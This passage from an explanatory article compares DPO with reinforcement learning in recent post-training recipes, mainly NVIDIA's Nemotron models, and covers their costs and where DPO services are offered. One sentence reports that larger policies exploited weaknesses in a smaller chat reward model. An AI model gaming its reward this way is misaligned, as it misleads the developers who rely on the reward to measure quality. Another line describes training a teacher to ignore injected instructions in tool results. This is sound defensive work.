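If the teacher gives a token a 40% probability and the student gives it 10%, the signal is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero.

NVIDIA's method resembles the merged policies in rewarded soups, but it combines the specialists through further training instead of averaging their parameters. Each prompt has only one teacher, so the method can't balance helpfulness and safety when they conflict on a single prompt. That teacher must already have learned to do so.

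Different teachers learned from different rewards:

- The safety teacher for tool use had to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, emails or other tool results. A program checked whether it had carried out the attacker's request.
- The factuality teacher earned rewards for declining to answer when it was unsure. NVIDIA adjusted this reward during training to balance accuracy against false answers, much as Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on harm.
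- The chat teacher learned from a reward model that reasons in words before it scores answers.

NVIDIA found that larger policies were better at exploiting weaknesses in the chat reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller than the policy, so it built a reward model from Ultra itself. This model can score answers on several written principles, which lets NVIDIA change what it rewards without training a new reward model. For Ultra, though, NVIDIA trained the policy on only the overall score.

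NVIDIA changed this four months later. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chat teacher for Super learns from the average of the scores on the individual criteria. The developer now chooses how to combine the criteria instead of relying on the reward model for an overall judgment. However, an average doesn't give any criterion strict priority.

In the same report, NVIDIA also balanced goals by changing the share of prompts that went to each teacher. In the first stage of combining the teachers, 35% of prompts went to the agentic teacher, which handles software and search tasks, 25% to the reasoning teacher and 20% to the chat teacher. Some abilities peaked early and then declined, so NVIDIA added a second stage that gave more weight to the abilities that improved more slowly. It raised the chat teacher's share to 30% and removed the agentic and reasoning teachers.

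### A small model for conversation

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) is a small model for voice assistants and game characters. NVIDIA started from Google's Gemma 4 and used only reinforcement learning, with both verifiable rewards and a reward model. It did not add a DPO stage, even though tone matters in both uses.

NVIDIA had also tried SFT first. This made the model better at using tools but worse at conversation, and its answers became longer. Reinforcement learning made answers longer too, so NVIDIA added length penalties. Alternately tightening and loosening the penalties improved accuracy while keeping the answers fairly short.

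The final model improved on most measures. Its score on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over several turns, rose from 42.1 to 53.1, but its score for emotional understanding fell slightly, from 41.2 to 39.4. Even after extensive training, NVIDIA found a prompt useful for controlling style. For spoken conversation, developers can switch on a mode that adds an instruction to be concise to the system prompt.

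### What other developers disclose

Alibaba and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, also relied heavily on reinforcement learning in 2025. Their main recipes for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 used SFT, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for some tasks and scores from models for others.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full datasets, reward weights and training settings for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether DPO plays a part in them. OpenAI's DPO service doesn't settle the question, because customers use it on models that OpenAI has already trained. The companies have disclosed some uses of reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues showed that OpenAI had used PPO to train policies about the size of GPT-4. Anthropic described reinforcement learning from AI feedback, guided by written principles, in 2022. Google's 2025 report on Gemini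 2.5 lists SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

### What a recipe can show

A published recipe shows what a developer judged worth the time and money, but not that the training method caused the result. Base models, data, reward models and tasks all changed between Llama 3 in 2024 and Nemotron 3.5 in 2026, so NVIDIA's preference for reinforcement learning doesn't mean Meta was wrong to use DPO.

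*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. It used RLOO because earlier research with similar preference data had found it substantially better than PPO and DPO.

| Reward model | Score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.4 |
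| Multilingual | 69.8 |
| Older baseline | 80.7 |
| English | 87.0 |

All three training runs used the same algorithm and starting model, but differences in the reward models and their prompts produced a 17-point spread. Someone who compared only the weakest run with a good DPO model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about reinforcement learning.

Comparisons within one recipe are better evidence, such as Ai2's finding that reinforcement learning works better after DPO, or NVIDIA's measurements of false tool calls before and after DPO. Existing equipment and staff also affect these decisions. A company that already runs reinforcement learning for code and math can add a chat reward with little extra effort, while a small team would have to build the whole system. Lambert suspects that this is why DPO rarely comes up at the leading labs, and he hypothesizes that DPO can produce a solid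 model but not the best one.

### What each method costs

Lambert points out that DPO's reference model never changes, so developers can calculate its probabilities for the stored answers in advance. This cuts peak memory by about half. Developers can't do this with RLHF because the policy generates the answers during training.

Reward models can require a lot of extra memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 550-billion-parameter policy take up 1.1 terabytes, and a reward model built from Ultra takes up another 1.1 terabytes. Verifiable rewards avoid this extra memory use, although running code or simulating a software environment also takes computing resources.

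Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Ai2 needed about 400,000 answers for Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 pairs, and it can reuse them in later runs. Nemotron 3.5 Super's general reinforcement learning used 8,192 answers per step, so its first 120 steps required about 983,000. The limit on each answer was 80,000 tokens, later raised to 128,000. These numbers can't give a compute ratio between the methods because the projects differ too much, but they show why sampling takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning with long answers.

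In Nano's DPO experiment, the model generated 64,000 answers in a single round before training, which took 50 steps. NVIDIA called the compute required negligible. Microsoft rates the compute needed for SFT as low, for DPO as moderate and for reinforcement fine-tuning as high, without giving figures.

The number of labels depends more on the goal than on the algorithm. *NEMO-4-PAYPAL* (2025) reports that PayPal used 5,594 training pairs and 1,863 validation pairs for a shopping assistant, while Tülu 3 used more than 60 times as many pairs to improve a wide range of skills. DPO needs some tuning. Ai2 tried different learning rates and dataset sizes for Olmo 3 and found that stopping early was important.

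### Where developers can still use DPO

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, including DPO. OpenAI's timeline has three steps:

- On May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access to training.
- On July 2, 2026, so did organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

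OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all fine-tuned versions of them on January 14, 2027, so a customer who trains one of these models on January 6 will be able to use it for only about eight days. GPT-4.1 nano was already shut down in October 2026.

Microsoft offered DPO through its Foundry platform as of February 2026. Under Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuning in general (2026), customers can use fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training on the base model ends, and fine-tuned GPT-4o models until March 31, 2027. New customers had to start fine-tuning by March 31, 2026.

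Together AI, a cloud company, also documents a DPO service. It recommends DPO for refining a model that already works and for reducing specific failures. If the new data differs greatly from what the model has seen, it recommends SFT first. The service reports the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, so a customer can see whether the preferred answers are becoming less likely.

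Developers can also train an open-weight model on their own hardware and keep using it for as long as they like. The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code, which Lambert prints in full.
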